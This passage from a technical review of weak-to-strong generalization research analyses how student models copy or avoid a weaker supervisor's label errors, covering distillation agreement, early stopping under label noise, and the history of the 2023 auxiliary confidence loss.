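The outcome depends on how the number of weak labels grows with *n*. Suppose both models have *n*<sup>2.5</sup> features, of which *n*<sup>0.5</sup> vary strongly, and these strong features stand out more clearly for the student than for the teacher. For one choice of how clearly they stand out, the theorem implies that the teacher approaches random guessing. The student approaches perfect accuracy with *n*<sup>1.4</sup> weak labels, but random guessing with *n*<sup>1.2</sup>.

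In the successful case, the student fits all of its teacher's training labels, including the wrong ones, without learning to make the same errors on new examples. The student is right on nearly all new examples and the teacher on about half, so they agree on only about half.

The theorem applies only if the student has more features than there are weak labels. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher once the labels far outnumber the features, which fits the earlier argument that unlimited data leads to a PGR of zero. They also expect, but haven't proved, that the student will imitate its teacher in some cases where features outnumber labels, if the teacher's errors lie along features that vary moderately for the student. The theory applies to fine-tuning a whole network only if training barely changes the weights.

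### Agreement with the supervisor by student size

Burns and colleagues tested the second claim by comparing students' answers with their supervisors' on test inputs. In all three task families, larger students agreed with their supervisors less. For language tasks and reward modelling, they also measured agreement only on inputs that the supervisor got wrong. On the language tasks, agreement fell especially sharply on these inputs. The decline also appeared when they compared probabilities instead of final answers.

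The chess evidence is weaker because it shows only overall agreement, and a student that departs from its supervisor's move may choose another bad one. PGR on chess also fell as students grew. Lower agreement could mean that larger students copied fewer errors or that they matched fewer of the supervisor's correct moves. The finding about errors therefore rests on two of the three families.

The paper is inconsistent about whether it used early stopping. Its main text calls the trend surprising partly because the students were trained without early stopping, but its appendix reports early stopping based on held-out weak labels for the language tasks.

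This inconsistency probably doesn't undermine the result. Accuracy on held-out weak labels is agreement with the supervisor on new inputs. Stopping training when this accuracy is highest should therefore favour imitation, yet large students still agreed with the supervisor less. The trend also appeared in the two families without early stopping.

The drop in accuracy during training seems hard to reconcile with this trend, because it affected students much larger than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues interpret the drop as the student learning its supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was small, accuracy usually kept rising.

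The two findings are compatible because one compares different students and the other follows a single student over time. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 30 of 100 test inputs. A small student might copy 24 of those errors throughout training, while a large one copies 12 at its best point and 17 at the end. If nothing else changes, the large student's accuracy falls by five points, but it still ends up copying seven fewer errors than the small one. A large student starts with more knowledge that the weak labels can override, so its accuracy can fall further.

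Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. Earlier work on network design supports the idea that how hard the errors are to learn, relative to the true task, matters more than the network's capacity. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed that a network is more robust to wrong labels when its structure suits the true task better than it suits the pattern of errors. They judge how well the structure suits a function by how many examples each part of the network needs to learn its part of that function.

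In one of their tests, networks had to find the largest number of connections at any point in a graph. The researchers added noise with an average of 10 to every training label, which made all the labels wrong and most of them too high. A network whose structure suited the task gave poor final answers, but its internal features still tracked the true answers closely.

Li and colleagues studied structure, not size or pretraining. But pretraining may reduce the number of examples a larger model needs to learn the task by more than it reduces the number needed to learn the supervisor's mistakes. If so, larger students should copy fewer mistakes from a limited dataset. By the same reasoning, the trend could reverse. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may represent human behaviour very well, which would make human errors easy to learn.

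### What distillation research had found

Burns and colleagues cite two earlier papers for the related observation that it is surprisingly hard to train a model to fit another model's predictions, even when it has the capacity to do so. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) is by far the closer of the two, and Izmailov also worked on the 2023 paper.

The students trained only on their teachers' outputs, with no correct labels. When an image network taught another with the same architecture on CIFAR-100, the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 generated images to the training set. The student was more accurate than its teacher when it had little data. With more data, it agreed with its teacher more often, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

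On the easier task of recognizing handwritten digits, Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on 200 examples. It reached about 85% accuracy, and they then used it to teach an identical network on up to several hundred thousand images. The student came to agree with its teacher on more than 99% of test images and was no more accurate. These results showed, two years before the OpenAI paper, that a student can surpass its teacher only by failing to copy it, and that more data can remove the advantage.

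They traced much of the student's failure to match its teacher to the training process. A small network taught by an identical one agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the student's starting weights were already close enough to the teacher's final ones, so an exact copy was possible, but ordinary training did not produce one. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference.

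This explains why a student imperfectly copies a teacher of the same size, but the 2023 finding is about how copying changes with the student's size. Stanton and colleagues also tested this, using groups of networks as teachers. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement with the teacher by at most 2 to 3 percentage points, and in one comparison a deeper student improved in accuracy but not in agreement. In *Assessing the Robustness of Bayesian Dark Knowledge to Posterior Uncertainty* (2019), larger students closed about 60% of the gap in prediction quality between them and their teacher.

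In both studies, larger students moved closer to the teacher, or at least no further away. But these teachers were better than their students, so a student that became more accurate would tend to agree with its teacher more. A 2023 student, however, could only become more accurate than its supervisor by disagreeing with it. The greater accuracy of larger students can therefore explain both trends in agreement, even though they are opposite.

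In another experiment, which comes closer to the 2023 measurement, Stanton and colleagues distilled networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative, using one, three or five networks as the teacher. Because the task has two classes, the agreement formulas give the shares of the teacher's correct answers and of its wrong answers that the student matched. The last two columns show these shares.

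| Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement | Correct answers matched | Wrong answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 92% | 65% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 93% | 74% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 94% | 77% |

The student matched the smallest share of its teacher's errors when the teacher was weakest, and it surpassed the teacher only in that case. This resembles the 2023 pattern, although here the teacher changed and the student did not. The accuracies also cover a narrow range, and the student would probably misclassify on its own the reviews that five networks together still get wrong.

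The other cited paper, on born-again networks, offers only indirect evidence about copying, because Furlanello and colleagues never measured agreement between students and teachers. They tied some students more closely to their teachers in several ways, such as sharing layers or penalising differences between internal features, and these students did slightly worse. They also trained two kinds of student from the same weak teachers. When the teacher had 25.3% error, a student of identical design had 24.4% error and a stronger student had 18.5%. The stronger student must have answered differently from its teacher on at least 6.8% of test images, but that doesn't establish that it copied fewer errors than the identical student.

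Earlier distillation studies had shown that students copy their teachers imperfectly and can benefit from doing so. The finding that larger students copy fewer of a weaker supervisor's errors appears to be new.

### How much of the agreement is copying

Stanton and colleagues also used a control that the 2023 comparison lacks. Two accurate models agree on many inputs just because both are right, so high agreement doesn't prove that one learned from the other. They therefore compared each student with a second student trained by a different teacher of the same kind. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did.

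The same problem affects shared errors, since some questions are hard for both the student and the supervisor. Fewer of these questions are hard for a larger student, so agreement on the supervisor's errors would fall with student size even if no student copied anything.

Of the two students in the medical study *HuluOPD*, the one that shared fewer wrong answers with the teacher after training was also the one whose agreement had risen more. Which student looks like the stronger imitator therefore depends on whether we measure final agreement or the change during training.

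For the 2023 students, a suitable baseline is how often a strong ceiling model makes the supervisor's errors, which indicates how many the student would share without copying. The paper's agreement figures don't include this comparison, so they show that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisors' wrong answers on new inputs, but not that larger students learn fewer errors from the weak labels.

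The trend may also be specific to the GPT-4 family. Wu and Sahai list five 2024 papers that study weak-to-strong training in other settings. Repeating the comparison across student sizes in such settings, with ceiling models as the baseline, would test how general the trend is and how much of it comes from copying.

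## Stopping training before the errors are learned

Burns and colleagues found that when a student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on new inputs often rose early in training and then fell. Earlier researchers had seen a similar rise and fall in networks trained on wrong labels, and stopping training early was a standard remedy. They attributed the fall to networks memorising individual wrong labels over many passes through the data. In the 2023 experiments, however, accuracy could start to fall before the student had seen any example twice.

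### Why networks learn shared patterns first

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. With the standard loss for classification, each example pulls the network's prediction towards its label. The strength of the pull is 1 minus the probability the network currently gives that label, so an example stops pulling once the network is sure of its label.

Suppose 100 examples share a pattern that identifies their true class, but 30 of them are mislabeled. For simplicity, assume the network gives the true class the same probability for all 100.

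| Probability of the true class | Total pull of the 70 correct labels | Total pull of the 30 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 21 |

At first the correct labels pull harder, and the network moves towards the true class for all 100 examples, including the mislabelled ones. The two pulls on the shared pattern balance when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.7. After that, it can reduce its loss only by using details that differ between examples, such as the background of one photograph. Each wrong label now pulls with a strength of 0.7 and each correct label with only 0.3, so the network mainly memorises the wrong labels.

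*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proved that even a linear classifier learns the true classes before it memorizes wrong labels. The inputs form two clouds of points, one for each class, in a space with slightly fewer dimensions than there are examples, and some of the labels are replaced at random. Early updates point roughly along the line between the centres of the clouds, so the classifier gets better at predicting the true class, even for mislabelled examples. With unlimited training, it reproduces every wrong label, because the space has enough directions unrelated to the true class for the classifier to single out individual examples.

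### Early learning in image networks

After Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit random labels, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, examined the order in which networks learn. They randomised the labels of 20% to 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest.

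The researchers also tracked how complicated the boundaries between the networks' predicted classes became. They counted the validation images whose predicted class would change after a tiny alteration to the pixels, since a more complicated boundary runs close to more images. This count rose greatly as the networks moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise.

Arpit and colleagues also trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the network classified many images correctly in almost every run and others wrongly in almost every run, which suggests that some images fit the common patterns much better than others. When the team replaced the images with random pixels, the examples differed no more than chance would produce.

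Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that early stopping can remove the effect of wrong labels completely. Their theorem represents each class by a number between −1 and 1 and has three main conditions:

- The inputs form tight clusters, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true class.
- In every cluster, the share of wrong labels is at most one eighth of the smallest gap between two class numbers.
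- The network has one sufficiently wide hidden layer, and training changes only the weights leading into it.

With two classes, labelled −1 and 1, the gap between labels is 2, so up to 25% of the labels in a cluster can be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, the gap is 2/9 and the limit falls to just under 3%. If the conditions hold, a network trained for a short time assigns the correct class to every input in the clusters, including the mislabelled training examples. The number of training steps needed grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of clusters.

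The proof compares how strongly different changes to the weights affect the network's outputs. Because the inputs in a cluster are nearly identical, a few kinds of change have a large effect, and these move the outputs for whole clusters together. The network learns the correct labels through these changes in a few steps. Giving one input a different output from its neighbours requires changes with only a weak effect, so fitting the wrong labels takes much longer. A separate theorem shows that the closer a mislabelled input is to a correctly labelled one, the further the weights must move from their starting values to fit even that one wrong label. In an experiment on MNIST with half the labels randomised, a network stopped early gave the correct class for almost all of its training images.

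This theorem limits only the share of errors in each cluster and doesn't require them to be random, so it could cover a weak supervisor whose mistakes are thinly scattered among similar inputs. But if the supervisor mislabels an entire cluster, there is no reason to expect a network trained from scratch to learn that error later than a correct answer, so early stopping offers no protection.

### Continuing to train without memorising

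Stopping early also ends any further learning from the correct labels. The method that Liu and colleagues proposed, early-learning regularization, lets training continue. For each training example, it keeps a running average of the network's predictions:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current prediction

An added loss term rewards the network for agreeing with this average. Because the average starts to form during the early phase, it tends to favour the true class even when the label is wrong. The added term cancels much of the wrong label's influence on training and keeps the correctly labelled examples from losing their influence.

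The table compares test accuracy with and without the added term.

| Dataset and label errors | Standard training | Early-learning regularization |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% random | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% random | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 42.7% | 73.3% |
| Clothing1M, about 38.5% real errors | 69.1% | 72.9% |

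The improvement is smallest on Clothing1M, the only dataset in the table with real errors. The network for that dataset was also pretrained, so the kind of error may not fully explain the smaller improvement. But the method depends on early predictions being mostly right, so if a network learns a systematic error early, the running average will preserve it.

### The decline in the 2023 students

To measure how much accuracy the students lost, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to find the best stopping point in each training run. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 percentage points higher there than at the end of training. Choosing the stopping point with held-out weak labels gained only about 5 of those points. On reward modelling, where PGR was only about 10%, the best stopping point added about 5 points.

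If the ceiling is 20 points of accuracy above the supervisor, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy. The true gains may be slightly smaller, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

The decline often began well before the end of the first pass through the data, whereas Arpit and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for 1,000 passes. Memorising one example's label reduces the loss only when that example comes up again, which never happens during a first pass. During that pass, a student can do better on new examples only by predicting more accurately how the supervisor will label them.

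At first, the student's predictions on new inputs improve as it learns the task. After that, it has only the supervisor's general habits left to learn. If a supervisor tends to mark long answers as correct, for example, the student may start to favour them too, which lowers its accuracy on new inputs.

The account of pulls suggests why this happens late. Once a student has learned the task, the examples that its supervisor mislabelled pull hardest. The pulls of random errors mostly cancel, but errors that follow a pattern pull the same way, so the student learns the pattern. The 2023 experiments with artificial errors support this explanation, since students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training, even though just as many labels were wrong.

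The closest precedent appeared seven months before the OpenAI paper. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on labels produced by simple rules. During training, they compared its answers on test examples with both the correct labels and the rules' labels. Early on, its answers matched the correct labels more closely than the rules' labels, although it had trained only on the latter. Later the answers drifted towards the rules' labels. Because this drift appeared on test examples, it can't have been only memorisation of the training set.

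Zhu and colleagues also found that the early advantage depended on pretraining. The standard RoBERTa was pretrained on 100 billion words. Versions pretrained on 1 million or 10 million words fitted the rules' labels sooner and struggled to outperform the rules at any point. This agrees with the 2023 results, in which the students with the most prior knowledge relative to their supervisors could also lose the most by learning their supervisors' errors.

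The rise and fall was therefore partly known. Earlier work had found it in a pretrained language model, on new inputs, and with errors that the model could learn, but the labels came from rules rather than a weaker model. We found no earlier report of a decline within a single pass through the training data, or of a decline that appears as the gap between student and supervisor widens.

### Choosing when to stop without correct labels

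The best stopping point has little practical use if finding it requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues say that their own use of correct labels is cheating and not a valid method. Held-out weak labels are a poor substitute because a model can score well on them by imitating the weak supervisor's errors.

Zhu and colleagues had already compared ways of choosing the training settings and stopping time for five methods of learning from rule-made labels, using eight language datasets. All five methods beat the rules when these choices were based on correct validation labels. With rule-made validation labels, they barely beat the rules and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

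The researchers then trained a model directly on the correct validation labels, and it beat the weak-supervision methods in almost every case. Ten to twenty correct examples per class were often enough in the classification tasks. For finding names in text, the model needed 50 to 400 correctly labelled sentences, depending on the dataset. Much of the reported benefit of weak supervision had depended on correct labels that could have been more useful as training data.

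The main 2023 language results avoid this problem, since the team chose stopping points with weak labels and the students still outperformed their supervisors. This seems to conflict with RoBERTa barely beating its rules under similar conditions. RoBERTa probably gained less partly because a language model can easily copy keyword rules, and the 2023 experiments showed that easily copied errors remove most of the student's advantage. The largest 2023 students were also far more capable than RoBERTa.

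By a rough calculation, a developer might need several hundred correct labels to choose a stopping point. Suppose a student is right on 75% of inputs at one point in training and 72% at a later one, and its answers at the two points differ on 10% of inputs in a two-class task. Detecting the three-point difference with reasonable confidence would take about 440 correct labels. A developer with that many could train on them instead, and the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest this would often be the better choice.

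They found that such training works best when the correct labels contradict the weak ones in about half of the examples. It worked much less well when more than 70% agreed, since examples where the labels agree do little to correct the student's mistakes and may reinforce them. In the problem that the 2023 experiment represents, correct labels would be most valuable where human supervisors are wrong, which is also where people are least able to provide them.

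### Proofs for weak-to-strong training

In 2025, theorists began to study early stopping in students trained by weaker models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes work from the same year by Medvedev and colleagues, in which the supervisor and student are random-feature networks of different widths. In that model, training changes only a linear part of the network. Oh and colleagues instead let the student learn its own features.

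In their model, each input has two patches that carry information about its class and one that contains only noise. Some of the informative signals are easy to learn and others are hard. In a picture of a dog, the face might be easy and the tail hard. The supervisor is a linear network that can use the easy signals but does no better than chance on inputs with only hard ones. The student has an extra layer and could in principle classify every input correctly.

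The student can improve on the supervisor by learning from inputs with both kinds of signal. The supervisor labels a picture with a face and a tail correctly because of the face, and the student can learn from that picture what a tail looks like and then recognise a dog from the tail alone. If 10% of inputs had only hard signals and the supervisor made no other errors, the supervisor would be right on 95% of inputs, while the student could approach 100%. The theory requires inputs with both signals to be much more common than those with only hard ones.

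Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student reaches almost perfect test accuracy while it still disagrees with a noticeable share of its training labels. In experiments, they also find that training until the student fits all the labels brings its error back close to the supervisor's. With less data, a student that fits every label can be either nearly perfect or much worse, depending on the number of examples.

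These results extend the older account of early learning to weak-to-strong training. However, each training step in this model uses the whole dataset, so the student repeatedly learns from the same examples. The model therefore doesn't explain why the 2023 students got worse within one pass through the data.

### When wrong labels come first

Networks don't always learn the correct labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Early in training, the networks fitted the randomly chosen wrong labels sooner than the correct ones. This happened with several training algorithms, and the difference was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

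Liu and Lu suggest that wrong labels can have a stronger effect per example when each update uses the whole training set. They found a similar order of learning on MNIST under the same kind of training. But full-batch updates can't be the whole explanation, because the 2019 and 2020 proofs that networks learn the correct pattern first both assume them.

The task probably matters as well. *Reason to Rote* studied small language models trained on ordinary four-digit addition with 5% wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct first digit for almost all the sums that had wrong answers in the training data. They began to memorise those wrong answers only after step 5,000.

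In ordinary addition, the first digits of the two numbers usually determine the first digit of the sum or narrow it to two possibilities, so a model can find a useful shared pattern quickly. Addition with remainders has no such shortcut. This might explain the difference between the two arithmetic studies, though not the result on MNIST.

A network that has memorised wrong labels may still contain the right rule. Liu and Lu trained networks on data in which 80% of the labels were wrong, then kept only the strongest repeating wave pattern in each unit's weights. The reduced networks were almost perfectly accurate on new sums. This method depends on knowing what form the solution takes, so it isn't a general replacement for early stopping.

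### Large networks that do not need early stopping

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, questioned whether random label errors make early stopping necessary. They trained image networks on 2,800 pictures of cats, 2,800 of dogs and 1,400 of cars from CIFAR-10, then tested the networks on new pictures of cats and dogs. The training pictures of cats and dogs had correct labels, while each car was labelled "cat" or "dog" at random.

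Smaller and shallower networks showed the familiar pattern of test accuracy falling as they memorised the cars. Larger and deeper networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and stopping earlier brought no visible benefit. The result was similar when the team randomised the labels of some cats and dogs instead of using cars.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová explain how this is possible with a simpler model, a kernel method, which makes predictions using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. One part of the measure, with strength *μ*<sub>rule</sub>, helps to learn the shared rule. The rest, with strength *μ*<sub>rest</sub>, makes it possible to fit individual labels. If a share ε of the labels is random, early stopping helps exactly when:

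*μ*<sub>rule</sub> / *μ*<sub>rest</sub> > 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The threshold is 1.03 when 10% of labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.44 at 50%, regardless of how much data there is. Below the threshold, the model has enough spare capacity to fit each random label without distorting the shared rule, but above it, fitting those labels eventually damages the rule. The theory doesn't explain how large image networks come to behave like models at or below the threshold.

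This finding is compatible with the 2023 decline because the two involve different kinds of label error. A large network can memorize random errors without repeating them on new inputs, but a weak supervisor's errors follow patterns that the network can learn and carry over. Large students may therefore need early stopping mainly when the label errors are systematic.

Large language models may not tolerate random label errors as well as these image networks do. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three models to classify reviews as positive or negative. Flipping 40% of the training labels lowered accuracy from 94% to 85% for the largest model, Llama-2 with seven billion parameters, and from 94% to 58% for a version of Qwen2 with half a billion. These are accuracies at the end of training, so they don't show whether stopping earlier would have helped.

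## The confidence loss and earlier methods that replace doubtful labels

A developer can adjust the labels during training instead of stopping before the student learns its supervisor's errors. The 2023 paper does this with an added loss term, the "auxiliary confidence loss", which mixes each weak label with the student's current answer so that the student can keep disagreeing with its supervisor. This term produced the paper's largest gains on the language tasks, but its formula dates from 2014.

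### Two ways to write the loss

Cross-entropy (CE), the standard loss for classification, is lowest when a model's predicted probabilities match the target. Burns and colleagues trained their students on a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's hard prediction)

On a two-class task, the weak label and the student's prediction are both probabilities of class 1. The hard prediction is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Setting α = 0 gives plain fine-tuning.

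Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the sum equals a single cross-entropy against a mixed target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hard prediction

Suppose the weak label is 0.3, the student predicts 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, so the student's hard prediction is 1. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. With α = 0.75, it is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The pull on the student is the target minus its current prediction.

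| α | Target | Pull on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | +0.225 |

Plain fine-tuning on an example moves the student towards its supervisor's answer. With the confidence loss, at either weight used in 2023 (0.5 or 0.75), the same example makes the student more confident in the opposite answer.

### The same formula in 2014

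Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, wanted to train image networks on data with wrong or missing labels. Their "hard bootstrapping" loss is:

loss = CE(network, β × given label + (1 − β) × network's hard prediction)

| Part of the target | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Label that may be wrong | given label | weak label |
| Model's own answer | most probable class | class chosen by the threshold |
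| Weight on the label | β | 1 − α |
| Weight on the model's own answer | 1 − β | α |

With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, the class chosen by the threshold is the most probable one, so replacing β with 1 − α turns the 2014 loss into the 2023 loss. The 2014 labels were hard and the 2023 language labels were soft, but the formula works with both. The formula was therefore known before 2023, and Burns and colleagues note the relation in an appendix.

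The reasoning was similar too. A wrong label usually conflicts with the labels of similar images, so it is reasonable to let a network that has learned from those images override it. Reed and colleagues also warned that trusting the labels too little could produce a "delusional agent".

They first tested the loss on handwritten digits after changing some of the labels, always replacing a given digit with the same wrong one. Hard bootstrapping greatly improved accuracy and worked best with a weight of 0.8 on the label and 0.2 on the network's answer. The other experiments used more realistic data.

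| Task | Standard loss | Hard bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in faces (accuracy) | 85.3% | 86.8% |
| Finding people in photographs (average precision) | 30.9% | 44.6% |
| Finding 200 kinds of object (mean average precision) | 39.8% | 40.3% |

Average precision combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the network finds. The large gain came on a task with missing labels, where the standard loss penalised the network for finding unlabelled people. A simpler rule that left the network's four most confident predictions out of the loss reached 44.1%, so most of this gain did not depend on the bootstrapping formula.

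### Earlier ways to reward confident predictions

Reed and colleagues also tried a soft version, which uses the network's probabilities instead of its most probable class. They point out that this is equivalent to entropy minimisation, a method from 2004. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class is certain.

Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed the method for datasets in which only some examples have labels:

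loss = CE on labelled examples + λ × entropy of predictions on unlabelled examples

The entropy term favours a boundary between classes that runs through regions with few examples. This helps when the classes form well-separated groups. In 75 artificial two-class settings, the average error fell from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every example had its correct label. In another test, the true boundary ran through the middle of each group, so the classes were not separated in this way. The method did no harm there, because λ, chosen by checking against held-out correct labels, was close to zero.

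*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied the idea to neural networks with hard predictions. At each update, the method labelled each unlabelled image with the network's most probable class. With 100 labelled digits, test error fell from 21.9% to 16.2%, and with 3,000 it fell from 3.7% to 2.8%.

Lee calls this equivalent to entropy minimisation. Both methods push predictions towards certainty, but they push hardest at different levels of confidence. On a two-class task with equal weights, if the student gives class 1 the probability *p*, the push from its own hard prediction is 1 − *p* and the push from the entropy term is *p*(1 − *p*) × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

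| Student's probability | Pull from hard prediction | Pull from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The hard prediction mainly affects answers the model is undecided about, while the entropy term mainly affects answers it is already fairly confident in. This may partly explain why hard bootstrapping beat soft bootstrapping in all of Reed and colleagues' comparisons. Burns and colleagues also found that an entropy term generally worked less well than their main loss when they fine-tuned whole models.

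Unlike the 2023 loss, both earlier methods used correct labels and encouraged confidence only on unlabelled examples. Bootstrapping trains on both the label and the model's own answer for the same example, and the two can conflict.

### How much weight the student's answer needs

The effect of the mixed target depends on whether α, the weight on the student's own hard prediction, is above or below one half. Suppose the supervisor is certain that an example belongs to class 0, while the student gives class 1 a probability above 0.5. The mixed target for class 1 is then α. If α is below one half, fitting the target moves the student's probability below 0.5 and changes its hard prediction to 0, matching the supervisor. If α is above one half, the student can fit the target perfectly and still disagree.

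A student that could fit each example separately would therefore eventually adopt every label its supervisor was certain about at α = 0.2, but could keep all its disagreements at α = 0.75. At exactly 0.5, any uncertainty in the weak label favours the student's own answer. Real networks fit many examples at once, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that the weights used in 2014 and 2023 can have very different effects in the same formula.

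A comparison in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) supports this. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing some labels with random ones. They tested the standard loss, hard bootstrapping with a fixed weight of 0.2 on the network's answer, and a "dynamic" version with a separate weight for each image. The table gives accuracy at the end of training.

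| Images with random labels | Standard loss | Fixed weight | Dynamic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| 50% | 55.9% | 56.4% | 65.0% |
| 80% | 25.3% | 25.7% | 64.2% |

The fixed weight made almost no difference. The dynamic weights rely on the fact that networks learn random wrong labels late. After each pass through the data, the researchers sorted the images' losses into two overlapping groups, a low one with mostly correct labels and a high one with mostly wrong labels. They used these groups to estimate the probability that each label was wrong, and weighted the network's own answer by that probability, so a very doubtful label could lose nearly all its influence.

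Much of the benefit came from preventing accuracy from falling late in training. With 80% random labels, accuracy peaked at 67.8% with the standard loss and 71.7% with the dynamic version, a much smaller difference than at the end of training.

A single fixed weight is also hard to choose. *L2B* (2022) found that the best weight for hard bootstrapping changes with the share of wrong labels, and a developer with only weak labels doesn't know that share.

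### What the 2023 version added

Burns and colleagues added three rules to the 2014 formula:

- **Batch threshold:** in each batch of training examples, the threshold moves so that exactly half of the student's hard predictions are 1.
- **Gradual increase:** α rises in a straight line from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training.
- **Weight by size:** the maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

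The gradual increase had precedents. Grandvalet and Bengio recommended raising λ slowly, and Lee kept the weight on the network's own labels at zero at first, then raised it linearly. Reed and colleagues suggested, as future work, a weight that changes over time. In 2021, *Background-Aware Pooling and Noise-Aware Loss for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* used such a weight in the soft version of its loss, lowering the weight on unreliable pixel labels from 1 to 0 during training.

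A delay gives the student time to learn the task before its own answers have much influence on training. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that the accuracy of a model's own labels early in training affects how many wrong labels it later fits.

For the largest 2023 students, α passes one half after about 13% of training. From then on, the student can keep disagreeing with even a completely certain weak label. The loss therefore resembles early stopping, since it tends to preserve the answers the student gave before learning many of its supervisor's errors. Early-learning regularization does something similar with a running average of predictions.

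I found no earlier version that sets the weight by model size. The rule makes sense if larger students give better answers, but it complicates comparisons between model sizes. When the largest students benefit most from the loss, it may be partly because they trained with a higher weight.

### When a student confirms its own mistakes

The confidence term reinforces the student's answers whether they are right or wrong. In the example with a weak label of 0.3 and a student prediction of 0.6, if the true class were 0, the supervisor would be right and training toward the target of 0.825 would make the student more confident in its mistake.

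Researchers call this confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo et al., 2019) showed that a network trained on its own labels without other safeguards overfits to the wrong ones. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reduced the problem, as did including a minimum number of correctly labelled examples in every batch. The second remedy is impossible if all the labels come from a weak supervisor, so the weak labels must keep the student tied to the task despite their errors.

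In the worst case, the student gives every example the same answer, which easily makes the loss small if its own predictions dominate the targets. Arazo and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined dynamic weights with mixup under heavy label noise. They added a penalty from *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), which grows as the network's average prediction moves away from the assumed share of each class. The penalty usually worked, but with 90% random labels on CIFAR-10, one version still fell to 9.9% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

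The batch threshold in the 2023 loss also guards against this. Suppose a student gives four examples the probabilities 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would put them all in class 1, but the batch threshold puts the lower two in class 0. If the example with a weak label of 0.3 is the one given 0.6, its target at α = 0.5 is 0.15 instead of 0.65.

This threshold makes sense only if about half of the examples belong to each class. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so this was true by design. Even so, a random batch of 32 examples rarely contains exactly 16 of each class. By a simple calculation, the threshold would give about two examples per batch the wrong hard prediction even if the student ranked all 32 perfectly.

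Balancing had little or no effect for most pairs of models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few cases. The simpler confidence terms the team tried, including entropy, could do harm without balancing or when one class was much more common than the other. For unbalanced tasks, the team recommends computing the class shares from the weak supervisor's predictions. But if the supervisor labels too many answers as correct, this bias would then affect the threshold as well as the labels.

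The team also tested a loss that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a weak label of 0.3 and a student prediction of 0.6 give a target of 0.39. In early tests on two language tasks, this loss beat plain fine-tuning but did much worse than the main loss.

### The effect on students of weak models

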